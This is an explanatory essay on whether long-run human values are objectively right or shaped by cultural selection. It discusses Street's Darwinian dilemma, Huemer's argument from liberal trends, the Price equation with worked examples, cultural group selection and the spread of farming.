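# Objective and evolved values in the long-run future, and the risk of settling on poor ones

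## What do objective, subjective and evolved mean when said of values?

Values are what people or societies care about and hold to be right, as distinct from their beliefs about facts. They change over time. Few people now defend the Atlantic slave trade, which governments and merchants ran openly for centuries. Philosophers, economists and scholars of cultural evolution disagree about where such change leads in the long run. Humanity's future may be very long. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that humans have existed for about 300,000 years, that a typical species lasts about a million, and that Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. If values keep changing for even a small part of that time, is there reason to expect them to improve?

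Natural selection has no goal, and as William FitzPatrick (2025) points out in *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, the idea that some conduct is "more evolved" and therefore superior has no meaning in terms of natural selection. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer believed that evolution did have a goal, and placed "permanently peaceful societies", whose members help one another, at its summit. Darwin's theory does not support this. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that people still sometimes picture evolution as a steady climb towards more worthwhile forms of life. He counters with dystopian scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex, intelligent organisation.

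Arguments about this often confuse what makes a value right with what makes it spread. For example, someone deciding how much to give to charity wants to know whether people really owe help to distant strangers, while an anthropologist wants to know why people in a given society believe they do. Even a complete explanation of why they believe it might not tell the donor whether it is true.

### What makes a value right

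By the usual definitions, given in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values* (Raibley, 2013), a fact about value is objective if it holds independently of anyone's beliefs, desires and other attitudes, and subjective if it depends on them. If knowledge is good whether or not anybody wants it, it is an objective good. If stealing is wrong because certain people disapprove of it, or would disapprove of it, its wrongness is subjective. Scholars usually class Plato, Aristotle and G. E. Moore as objectivists, and Hume, Nietzsche and Dewey as subjectivists. Kant and Mill are harder to place, partly because their views mix the two.

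The objective account is commonly called moral realism. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against the view, defines it as the claim that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, from raw desires to considered judgements. Realists can accept that Hitler's depravity depended on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. They hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what anyone thinks about it, or would think after long reflection.

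Subjectivism holds that what is valuable depends on someone's attitudes, either the ones they have or the ones they would have under better conditions. Its crudest form says that good is whatever I like. Constructivism is a related but more careful view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists accept that there are truths about what people ought to do, but hold that these truths consist in what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. In the version that Street uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have that reason would survive in "reflective equilibrium", the state someone reaches after testing all their value judgements against one another and resolving the conflicts. People can therefore get their own values wrong. For example, a man who thinks that he may treat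 outsiders worse is mistaken if that thought would not survive the test.

Constructivism is hard to place in the usual classification because the truths it describes do not depend on what anyone judges today, but do depend on what agents would accept on reflection. Because of that dependence, constructivism of Street's kind is subjective under the definition above.

Objectivists and subjectivists can agree about which things are good. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003) explains why in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, using an analogy from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. In chess, a white rook on a1 may take a black queen on a7 if no piece stands between them. The position on the board makes the move legal, but only because chess players keep to a shared set of rules. For a subjectivist, a painting's features likewise make it valuable, and the attitudes of people who care about it for its own sake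 play the part of the rules. An objectivist can prize the same painting for the same features and deny only that its value depends on anyone's attitude. Two people could therefore agree on how to rank every possible future and still disagree about whether that ranking would be true if nobody cared.

A terminal value is something people care about for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they care about for what it brings. When inns open along a road, families may stop taking in travellers but still care just as much about their welfare, which is the terminal value behind the custom. A historical change in norms is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that terminal values have changed. People who disagree about politics may also share terminal values. Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that a socialist and a conservative may both want to benefit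 the public and differ mainly over how to do it, in which case better social science might bring them together.

### What makes a value spread

People learn values from parents, teachers and neighbours, and several processes affect which values become common. People may reason their way to a value, copy those with prestige, or obey those with military power. Values can also spread by selection, when the people or groups that hold one value survive, multiply or attract imitators more than those that hold another. To call a value "evolved" is to claim that it became common through selection.

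Fitness is how successfully a trait, a value or a group leaves copies of itself. A value is adaptive if it raises fitness in the present environment, and maladaptive if it lowers it. As an example of a maladaptive value, Street describes a creature that treats danger to its own life as a reason to do something. It would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and the value would die out with it.

A value can spread quickly and still be unfit over the longer run. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) imagines someone who may look like an evolutionary winner because their efforts are making the colour purple more common. But the habits and resources that go into promoting purple form a package. If wider use of purple does not help the rest of the package to reproduce, the promoters will dwindle relative to their rivals, and purple will eventually become less common too.

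None of this settles what is right. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill the cubs they did not father, probably because evolution favoured the habit, and nobody thinks this would excuse a similar tendency in human stepfathers. FitzPatrick's general point is that we can infer nothing about whether a trait is good from the fact that it is an adaptation. An evolutionary origin also does not make a value bad, or even suspect, without further argument.

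The same caution applies to trends. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have grown more liberal throughout history because liberalism is objectively correct. A dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), compares this to fashion. Ornate dress lost its prestige once the Industrial Revolution let the middle class afford it, and fashion turned plainer. That long trend had an economic cause and doesn't show that plain clothes are objectively correct. Rising wealth might or might not explain liberal values in a similar way. The trend alone can't settle this, because we would expect it under either explanation.

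The forum post *Value evolution* takes this scepticism further, claiming that values become more adaptive over time but that nobody could have evidence, even in principle, that they have become better. The second claim follows only if all evidence comes from observation. Mathematicians establish theorems by proof rather than observation, and many philosophers hold that ethics likewise has its own standards of argument. If they are right, the case that abolition was an improvement rests on what slavery does to people, and how abolitionists won is a separate question.

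### Why "objective" and "evolved" are not opposites

An account of what makes values right leaves open what spreads them, so different views on the two questions can be combined. Realists can accept that selection shaped moral belief. According to FitzPatrick, David Copp does so and thinks the result is broadly reliable. Subjectivists can give reasoning a large role. The table shows four combinations.

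| What makes values right | What mainly shapes or spreads them | Holder or example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective facts | Reasoning | Huemer: societies become more liberal as people come to see that liberalism is correct |
| Objective facts | Selection | Copp: moral truths concern what lets societies meet their basic needs, and selection pushed moral beliefs towards much the same thing |
| Someone's attitudes | Reasoning | A possibility that Assadi discusses: people with different values refine them by the same procedure and reach the same result |
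| Someone's attitudes | Selection | Street: selection did much to supply our starting attitudes, and value depends on how those attitudes stand up to one another |

Copp's combination is the most disputed. Street objects by presenting realists with a dilemma. If selection shaped our values without regard to objective truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the values to match those truths, and realists should conclude that most of their moral judgements are probably off track. If realists reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and it is worse than a simpler one, which is that certain judgements helped our ancestors to survive and have children whether or not they were true.

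This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know objective values through evolved instincts, but it does not show that objective and evolved values cannot both exist. The first half of the dilemma describes a consistent world that contains both, in which the evolved values fail to match the objective ones. A realist who thinks about the far future has to take that possibility seriously.

Some writers have used evolution to argue that ethics is an illusion, and others have used it to justify particular norms. In *Evolution and ethics*, Sober (1998) observes that no one can consistently do both.

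### Ranking values by fitness and by goodness

A value's fitness, meaning how well it spreads, can differ greatly from its goodness, but some values have both. In a dry country with few wells, for example, custom might oblige every household to shelter any stranger who asks. Families that kept the custom would hear the news, make trading partners and find a bed when they travelled. They would prosper, other families would copy them, and the custom would spread. It would be fit, and most people would also call it good.

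Now suppose that honour also requires a feast, and that the head of the household provides it by letting the servants go hungry. The feast still wins allies and neighbours still copy it, so the custom is at least as fit as before. But it has become a bad custom, because it harms people who have no say in it.

In another variation on the simple version, again without the feast, the travellers accept shelter but never return it. The hosts' stores run low, and when famine comes, only the families that bolted their doors have grain left. Those families survive and settle the hosts' land, and after a generation or two hardly anyone keeps the old custom. In this case hospitality was good but maladaptive, and something worse replaced it.

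Real beliefs can have the same profile. Some people think that they should impoverish themselves and have fewer children to help distant strangers. FitzPatrick finds it hard to see how evolutionary influences could explain such a belief, which looks more like the product of moral reflection. But the belief may not last. Hanson imagines someone who builds a bridge that benefits everyone, at some cost to the long-run reproduction of whatever led them to build it. Future generations will then contain fewer such builders. Is civilisation better off with more bridges now and fewer later? This does not mean that building the bridge was wrong, but it does give people who care about good values a reason to care about fitness as well.

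Sets of values can therefore be ranked in two ways. The fitness ranking orders them by how well they replicate in a given environment and against given rivals. The order can change when the environment does, as it did for the hosts. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that biologists count the offspring of relatives as well as direct descendants, and that the right measure for evolution without genes is unclear. The goodness ranking orders the same sets by how good they are. Realists think facts independent of anyone's attitudes settle that order, while subjectivists think attitudes settle it and must then say whose. Either way, the ranking may contain ties and gaps, and no one knows all of it.

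The rankings may agree in places. Hanson allows that a society might reach an equilibrium in which the values that most help reproduction also serve other things people want, but doubts that it would be easy to maintain for long. So anyone who expects values to improve over thousands of years needs a reason to think either that the rankings will stay close or that reasoning can lead a society to better values when selection favors worse ones.

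Otherwise things can go wrong in several ways. A society can get stuck at a low peak, where every small change to its values makes them less fit and so dies out, even though a far better set exists some distance away. If a society's values could settle in more than one place over the long term, as Ord suggests they may, early choices could decide where they end up.

Competition can also lead a society to a future that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi calls an "evolutionary future". Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, outnumbered them and took their territory, even though the farmers were more malnourished and diseased. An evolutionary future could still turn out well, but competition favours whatever competes best, whether or not it is good.

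Values can also drift without guidance. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk, Hanson worries that the world now has far fewer separate cultures and much less famine and war, so selection is weaker, yet norms keep changing fast. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson doubts that reason is the main driver of these changes.

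## How does selection shape the values people hold?

Selection can change a society's values when its members differ in what they value, learners come to resemble the people they learn from, and the differences affect how many learners each value gains. This doesn't require genes. The philosopher Lewens notes in *Cultural selection* (2024) that Darwin applied natural selection to words, with the shorter and easier ones surviving, and to tribes, whose members might inspire one another to loyalty and courage.

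### How values pass from person to person

New versions of a norm appear when people misunderstand it, adapt it to a new problem, borrow from neighbours or set out to reform it. Whether a new version lasts depends on who copies whom. A value that passes only from parent to child can spread only if the people who hold it raise more children than others do. Values that also pass between friends, or from one teacher to hundreds of pupils, may spread even if their holders have few children or, like celibate monks, none.

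People copy each other closely. In experiments, children reproduce all of an adult's actions, even those that contribute nothing to the result, while chimpanzees tend to copy only what gets them the reward. Copying everything wastes some effort but preserves customs whose purpose nobody can explain. Learners are also selective. Preschool children prefer to learn from people who share their accent, and a 16-month-old will correct an adult who calls a shoe a ball. Adults tend to copy whoever is doing best if they can tell who that is, and otherwise follow the majority. Copying successful people can spread values that had nothing to do with their success. For example, the apprentices of a rich, devout merchant may adopt his religious practices as well as his bookkeeping methods.

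Conformity here means being disproportionately likely to adopt the majority's view. Suppose 60% of a village thinks children must repay their dead parents' debts. Someone who copied a villager at random would have a 60% chance of adopting that view, but a conformist's chance is higher, perhaps 75%. Conformity therefore makes common values more common and keeps out rare ones, whatever their merits. Punishment can similarly hold almost any norm in place if it burdens the punisher little and the offender a lot.

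### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect transmission:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × d) / w̄

The variable z is 1 for a person who holds the value and 0 for a person who does not. Its average, z̄, is the share of the population that holds the value, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation. Each person leaves w children, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when holders leave more children on average than other people, so the term containing it measures selection. For each parent, d is the average z of their children minus their own z, and E means the average over all parents. The term containing d measures gains and losses in transmission.

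For example, suppose that half of a group of 100 adults hold a value and, for simplicity, that each child has one parent. Each holder has two children, and each of the other adults has one. A fifth of the holders' children drop the value, and none of the other adults' children adopt it.

| | Parents | Children each | All children | Children who hold the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | 50 | 2 | 100 | 80 |
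| Others | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1.5 on average | 150 | 80 |

If every child kept the parent's value, 100 of the 150 children would hold it, and the share would rise from 50% to 66.7%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.25, so selection adds 0.25/1.5, or 16.7 percentage points. Half the parents hold the value, each of them has two children, and a fifth of those children don't keep it. Transmission losses therefore average 0.2 per parent, which subtracts 0.2/1.5, or 13.3 points. The share ends at 53.3%.

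Small changes in the rate of loss have large effects. If a quarter of the holders' children dropped the value, the losses would cancel the whole gain. If a fifth drop it in every generation, the share rises slowly and levels off at 60%. If half dropped it, the value would eventually die out, even though its holders had twice as many children as everyone else.

The equation divides change in a value's frequency between selection and transmission, but does not explain why holders of the value have more children or why some of those children abandon it. Lewens argues that even this division is difficult for culture, because it requires a clear distinction between how many offspring something has and how closely they resemble it. Suppose 1,000 people hear a preacher and 100 convert. We could count 100 cultural offspring who all resemble the preacher, or 1,000 offspring, most of whom do not. The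 number of converts is the same either way, but the two counts attribute different amounts of the change to selection and transmission.

### Selection between groups

Some values disadvantage the people who hold them but help the rest of their group. Selection within a group works against these values, but they may spread through cultural group selection, in which groups that hold a value grow, survive, or attract imitators and migrants more than other groups do.

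Suppose two coastal villages have 100 people each. In the first, 80 people work on the sea wall because they think it is their duty, and in the second only 20 do. Each person has one child plus the fraction of their village that works on the wall, except that workers have 0.2 fewer. Workers in the first village therefore have 1.6 children each and the rest have 1.8. If children inherit their parents' values, the share of workers falls from 80% to 78% in the first village and from 20% to 17% in the second. But the first village grows so much faster that the share across both villages rises from 50% to 53%.

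If people had moved around until each village had 50 workers, workers would leave 1.3 children each and others 1.5, and the overall share of workers would fall to 46%. The norm declines because the villages no longer differ, even though the costs and benefits of the work are unchanged.

Biologists measure such differences with a statistic called F_ST, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. The Price equation implies that a norm that imposes a loss on each holder can spread only if the group's gain when everyone holds it is more than (1 − F_ST)/F_ST times that loss. If F_ST is 0.01, the gain must be more than 99 times the loss. If F_ST is 0.1, it must be more than 9 times the loss. In the original pair of villages, F_ST is 0.36, so the gain must be more than about 1.8 times the loss, and it is actually 4 times the loss.

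Differences between groups also have to last. In the example, the share of workers keeps falling inside both villages, so its overall rise would eventually reverse unless something kept the share high in the first village. Conformity and punishment can do this by leading newcomers to adopt the local norm. Differences in dialect, dress and religion help by showing people whom to copy. In *Cultural Network Structure*, Hanson says selection on groups works best when people have many more ties within their cluster than across clusters. He thinks norms about democracy, gender equality and parenting came mostly from such selection, but offers no measurement that would separate it from other causes.

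### The evidence for cultural group selection

Peter Richerson and colleagues (2016) assembled evidence that cultural group selection helps explain why humans cooperate in large groups of non-relatives. The journal published their article with 27 commentaries, many of them critical. In one of these, *Human cooperation shows the distinctive signatures of adaptations to small-scale social life*, Tooby and Cosmides (2016) argue that instincts for exchange, alliance and reputation evolved in small bands but can support much larger societies, just as eyes that evolved to see nearby things can also see stars. If they are right, the size of modern societies is not in itself evidence of group selection.

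Societies seem to inherit norms from their ancestors. A comparison of 47 traits in 277 African societies found that family and kinship customs closely followed linguistic ancestry, but the division of labour between the sexes spread readily between unrelated neighbours.

Groups also differ in their values. Richerson and colleagues used opinion surveys to calculate F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, and got results from about 0.01 to just over 0.6. The highest came from comparing Saudi and Lebanese views on the role of clergy in politics. For neighbouring groups, cultural differences are roughly ten times as large as genetic ones. But people's survey answers may not match their behaviour, and some apparent boundaries between groups may be gradual changes over distance. In a study of 700 versions of a European folktale, distance explained 6.6% of the variation, while ethnic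 and linguistic boundaries explained only 3.7%. If norms blend into one another in the same way, there are fewer distinct groups for selection to act on.

War provides the most direct evidence. In the nineteenth century the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka. On one anthropologist's account, Nuer rules about bride-price led them to keep track of more distant kin, so they could muster larger war parties, and they absorbed the people they defeated. The Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, have no formal leaders, yet their average cattle raid involves 315 men, most of them not close relatives. Peers punish cowardice. These norms support large-scale cooperation, but this alone does not show that competition between groups created them.

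Turchin and Currie, in another of the commentaries, describe a computer simulation they tested against history. In it, cooperative norms spread only because they helped societies compete with one another, and horse-based warfare made that competition fiercer. The simulation matched the locations of empires over 3,000 years quite well, and the match got much worse when they switched off some of its important parameters. They call the results preliminary and have yet to test the model against rival theories.

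Firms compete more peacefully. German dye makers hired university chemists, set up the first industrial research laboratories, and by 1900 dominated a market that British firms had pioneered. British and American firms later copied them. One commentator objected that firms copy profitable practices out of self-interest, so such copying gives little reason to expect self-sacrifice to spread. Richerson and colleagues replied that imitators often cannot tell which parts of an institution make it work, and may also copy parts that go against their own interests.

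The evidence from religion is mixed. Among more than 800 American communes, those that required burdensome rituals tended to last longer. But when Catholicism spread through Mexico after the Spanish conquest, local people took up the saints' names while keeping many of their own practices. Maya saints became local figures, and the wider common identity that had helped the Spanish win did not spread with the saints.

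Experimental games are also hard to interpret. In 16 societies, researchers let players contribute to a common pot and pay to punish one another. Cooperation was high where players punished those who gave too little, and low where they punished generous players too. This difference seems to reflect norms, but behaviour in similar games also differed substantially between villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of India, partly because of population size, age and sex. The Korwa players were also less likely to copy more generous behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides add that generosity can depend on the options offered. In the "dictator game", many players give some money to a stranger who has no say, but they stop giving once the rules also let them take money from the stranger. Richerson and colleagues answered that the players took only modest amounts.

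They also accept that nobody has accurately measured how strong any form of cultural group selection is. Their evidence makes it likely that some norms spread this way, especially through war, but does not show that most of today's values did.

### Power, attraction and argument

Some norms prevail because powerful people impose them. Tswana chiefs in southern Africa banned beer and set up a police system. When a Cheyenne man borrowed a horse without asking, the military chiefs settled the quarrel and then announced a rule against it, with a whipping for anyone who tried to keep a horse taken this way. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that coalitions of the majority controlled human bands from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic and deliberately shaped moral norms to serve the common good. If so, norms could benefit the group without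 any competition between groups. The evidence about these bands is indirect, but recorded societies make rules this way often enough for the proposal to be plausible.

Power can also change norms much faster than the extinction of groups can. Researchers used the rate at which groups in Papua New Guinea died out or broke up to estimate that a norm that helped groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the French Revolution swept away in a thousand days institutions that had developed over a thousand years. They attribute rapid moral change to rivals who recruit allies to support rules that serve their own interests. Selection could still act on the new rules, since a society with disastrous ones may not survive, but it would not explain why the rules changed.

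Another rival explanation is cultural attraction, in which learners partly reconstruct what they learn and many of them alter it in the same direction. Lewens gives the example of the Tukanoan people of Amazonia, who make bread from poisonous manioc and wait two days before they consider it ready to cook. He argues that blind copying cannot explain how they arrived at an effective method, and that part of the explanation is that people like fermented food. Some moral ideas may have a similar appeal. For example, a story in which a cheat gets caught may be more satisfying to retell than one in which the cheat prospers.

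In the Price equation, attraction counts as a gain in transmission. Suppose that half of a population holds a value and that everyone has one child. If all the holders' children keep the value and a fifth of the other children adopt it because they find it appealing, the share of people who hold it rises from 50% to 60% in one generation, even though holders have no more children than anyone else.

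Deliberate argument can produce the same gain. According to Lewens, Darwin used selection to explain how concern for others first spread beyond the family, but used language, experience and reasoning to explain how moral rules improved afterwards. Darwin thought that once people sympathise with fellow citizens they have never met, only an artificial barrier stops them from sympathising with people of all nations. The history of a value can therefore include both selection, which supplies the sympathy, and argument, which widens it. The equation would record how many people changed their minds, regardless of whether the argument that persuaded them was good or bad.

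### The spread of farming

The rise of farming is the best-known case of a way of life that may have spread through competition while making people worse off. Assadi uses it as an example of a change that nobody chose. On this account, competition for land gradually forced hunter-gatherers to move away, die or take up farming, and nobody at the time could have coordinated a different outcome. Assadi calls this "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence.

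There is good evidence that farmers' numbers grew. According to *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers*, food surpluses raised fertility, and mothers weaned their children earlier and had the next child sooner. Infectious disease and nutritional deficiency increased at the same time. *Identification of microbial pathogens in Neolithic Scandinavian humans* recounts that ancient DNA suggests farming arrived in Europe largely with migrants from Anatolia. This fits farmers expanding into new land better than foragers simply copying them.

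Skeletons fairly consistently show worse health after the transition to farming. A systematic review described in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found falling stature in 14 analyses, from populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* lists famine, a narrower range of nutrients and greater exposure to infection in settled communities among the likely causes. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. In some regions, however, stature held steady or rose, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers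 often differed less than older studies suggested.

People took up farming even though early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging did. *Spread of the cycles* suggests that population density explains why. As more people forage in the same area, each extra hour of work brings in less, while early farmers with plenty of land to clear could expect fairly constant returns. At some density, it becomes worthwhile to grow a few crops alongside foraging. People may have made the change in many small steps, as *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* proposes for the Fertile Crescent, and each step could have been sensible.

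This explanation does not require farmers to have driven anyone off their land. Some societies also later went back to foraging, which would be surprising if competition had always made farming compulsory. There is good evidence that farming spread and that health often suffered. The evidence that competition between communities drove the spread is fairly strong for Europe, where migrants brought farming with them, but weaker for the world as a whole.

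### Forager and farmer values

Hanson has suggested that farming changed people's values. On this view, foragers valued sharing, leisure and personal freedom. Farming communities came to value hard work, property, obedience and sexual restraint because groups with those norms did better. As industry later made people rich and safe, the pressures that had sustained these farmer values weakened, and attitudes moved partway back toward those of foragers.

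Skeletons can show hunger and disease but not what people admired, so evidence about health does little to support claims about their values. Living foragers also differ a good deal in their norms, so it is risky to speak of a single set of forager values. The Turkana are a partial counterexample to the claim that producing food brings hierarchy. About a million of them live mainly by herding and trade, with institutions much like those of foragers. Herding may, however, have different effects from growing crops.

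A good test would compare closely related peoples, only some of whom took up farming, to separate the effects of farming from those of shared ancestry. To test the supposed return to forager values, researchers would need to follow families as they grew richer and see whether their values changed, and changed back if they became poor again. Without such comparisons, the claim is a conjecture that fits a broad historical pattern.

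A return within a few generations would also be too fast for the replacement of groups to explain. Persuasion or imitation could have caused it, or people may have flexible dispositions that respond to scarcity and safety. If such dispositions are responsible, farmer values were partly a reaction to hardship and could come back if hardship did.

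## If some values are objectively right, will societies find them?

People who believe in objective values have a natural reason for hope about the long run. Most societies once held mistaken views about the causes of disease and the age of the Earth, and scientists around the world now largely agree on both. Perhaps moral knowledge spreads in the same way, only more slowly. This hope depends on four claims:

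1. Some values are objectively right.
2. People who reason carefully can discover which ones.
3. People who discover them become motivated to act on them.
4. People with that motivation have enough power to decide how society runs.

If all four are true, we should expect societies to end up with the right values. But each could fail on its own. If there are no objective values, people might still reason carefully, agree and act together, but what they agreed on would be no more correct than driving on the left. If there are objective values, some may be beyond our reach. For example, there might be a right answer to whether it is good to create extra happy people, but no argument humans could follow that settles it. People might also know what is right without being motivated to do it. Most people in a rich city might accept that they should give away a third of their income and still spend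 it on themselves. And an island of committed pacifists could be right about war and still be conquered.

The hope is more fragile than it looks because it requires all four claims to be true. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The claim that people can discover moral truths has attracted the most criticism. Street's argument against realism, mentioned earlier, attacks it in five steps:

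1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence was related to the objective truths about value or that it was not.
3. If it was not, most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
4. If it was, selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists therefore cannot account for the way evolution shaped our values.

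Street supports the first step with judgements that are common across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay good treatment. Creatures with the opposite values would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food, so the tendency is probably older than language. Street thinks that selection acted on simple feelings like these, which then influenced people's considered moral opinions, along with culture and reasoning. The argument relies on evolutionary hypotheses that could turn out to be false.

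If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, Street says, relying on it to give us the right values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. We might get there, but only by luck. To the objection that people can correct their values by reasoning about them, Street replies that moral reasoning always tests some value judgements against others. If most of the judgements we began with were wrong, we would be using bad judgements to correct bad judgements. A society that started out convinced that outsiders don't matter might reason consistently for centuries and only mistreat them more thoroughly.

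As described earlier, parents who felt they ought to care for their children kept more of them alive, whether or not that feeling matched a moral truth. This explanation is simpler than supposing that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street argues that it is also clearer. An animal that notices a predator lives longer, but it is hard to see how noticing a moral truth would help, apart from the behaviour it leads to. The simpler explanation also accounts for tendencies that many people now think are mistaken, such as favouring one's own group. That bias would be harder to explain if selection had equipped us to perceive moral truth, since nearly everyone has it.

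This comparison is convincing as biology. It is less clear that our values are probably wrong if evolution did not select them for being true, and most realist replies focus on that inference.

### Can reason or good fortune rescue moral knowledge?

People can do astrophysics, even though it did not help their ancestors survive, because they have more general abilities that were useful for other reasons. Moral knowledge could be a by-product in the same way. Street objects that grasping moral truths would take a sophisticated, specialised ability, and that such abilities, like the human eye, do not arise by accident.

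In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer holds that people grasp moral truths with the same faculty of reason they use in mathematics, without needing a specialised ability for ethics. If moral facts were unknowable because they don't cause anything to happen, mathematical facts would be unknowable for the same reason.

This answers the point about specialisation well, but it does not address the problem of starting points. Mathematicians can agree on what follows from a set of axioms without agreeing that the axioms are true. Moral reasoners need premises about what matters, and Street claims that selection supplied many of them. People can discover by reasoning that two of their values conflict without discovering which to give up.

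Another reply, defended by the philosopher David Enoch, is a third-factor account, which holds that something else links our values to the truth. Selection favoured creatures that valued survival, because they were more likely to survive. If survival is generally good, these creatures came to value something that really is good, even though their values were not selected for being true.

The difficulty is that we believe survival is good at least partly because selection made us value it. Intelligent bees that had evolved to prize dying for the hive could use the same argument to conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. Defenders answer that we have to trust some of our beliefs to check any of them, just as nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using them. That may entitle people to keep their values. But it only helps those who started with roughly the right values,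 so it gives no reason to expect that societies with very different starting points would find them.

Pain may be the best case for realists, because it seems bad regardless of culture. Street answers with a second dilemma. If pain is a sensation that someone could enjoy, as people enjoy a massage, it is hard to see why it would be bad for a person who did enjoy it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it wants it to stop, its badness depends on that creature's attitude. Some realists reply that they only meant values to be independent of people's beliefs and judgements, and that a raw feeling of distress is neither. On this looser definition, the badness of agony could be one objective truth that almost anyone can recognise. That would be useful, but a society would still have to work out how to weigh one person's pain against another's freedom.

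Other philosophers defend the idea that selection tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. It is most plausible on a view like Copp's, in which moral facts are ordinary natural facts about what societies need, since our ancestors would have benefited from noticing those. Street replies that we still have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and that selection has influenced the values we use to decide. This applies whether we think the good of a society is its stability or the happiness of its members.

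### Which values does debunking affect?

Debunking a belief means showing that whatever produced it had nothing to do with whether it is true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a pill that makes people believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that someone had given you the pill, you would lose your reason for holding the belief, though this wouldn't show that the belief is false.

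Dale and Saad distinguish global arguments, which apply to all values of a given kind, from local ones, which apply to a few. Street's argument is global. Philosophers have made local arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Global arguments are probably less plausible, because it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what we believe about a subject.

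Local arguments are also more useful to a society that wants to improve its values, because they suggest where its mistakes might be. For example, if selection explains why people favour themselves but not why some people care equally about everyone, the case for equal concern becomes relatively stronger. But Dale and Saad warn that someone who rejects prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. We need some other way to tell which instincts to trust.

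The size of the error matters too. A debunking argument might show only that our values are unlikely to be exactly right, which a society could tolerate, or it might show that they are disastrously wrong. In most cases, debunking should lower our confidence in a value without eliminating it.

Becoming a subjectivist does not entirely remove the problem. Suppose that what is right depends on what people would accept if they had full information. Someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might abandon that belief if they learned that the feeling behind it evolved to cope with scarcity. Dale and Saad point out that in such a case, evidence about evolution would count against the belief by the subjectivist's own standard.

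### Huemer's argument from history

If people can discover moral truths, history should show some sign of it. Huemer thinks it does, in a long shift toward liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Most of the world has abolished judicial torture. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half now are. These changes concern different issues, but they have moved in the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society, so they do not look random.

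Huemer argues that natural selection cannot explain the shift toward liberal values. If liberal values had always been adaptive, they should have become common long before recorded history. If they have never been adaptive, selection might explain the older values but not the liberal ones that replaced them. If they became adaptive only recently, liberals must have been having more children than their opponents, which Huemer sees no reason to believe. Racial segregation lost its respectability in the United States within decades, and nobody thinks this happened because segregationists stopped having children.

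Huemer instead proposes a long series of small corrections, which don't require anyone to see the whole truth. Some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. They tend to argue well, and many are writers, teachers or leaders, so they have more influence than most. The next generation grows up with the improved norms and can notice mistakes that the previous one missed. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists.

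The argument that natural selection can't explain recent values is strong, but it is about genes. Cultural selection can work much faster, and many antirealists never claimed that genes explained recent values. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, makes this point and argues that liberal trends in different areas are less of a coincidence than they seem, because they influence one another. Countries also copy each other, adopt similar technologies and economies, and face similar problems of cooperation as trade grows. Hopster accepts that there is a general trend, but thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests and that people notice it partly because they select examples and look at history from a Western perspective.

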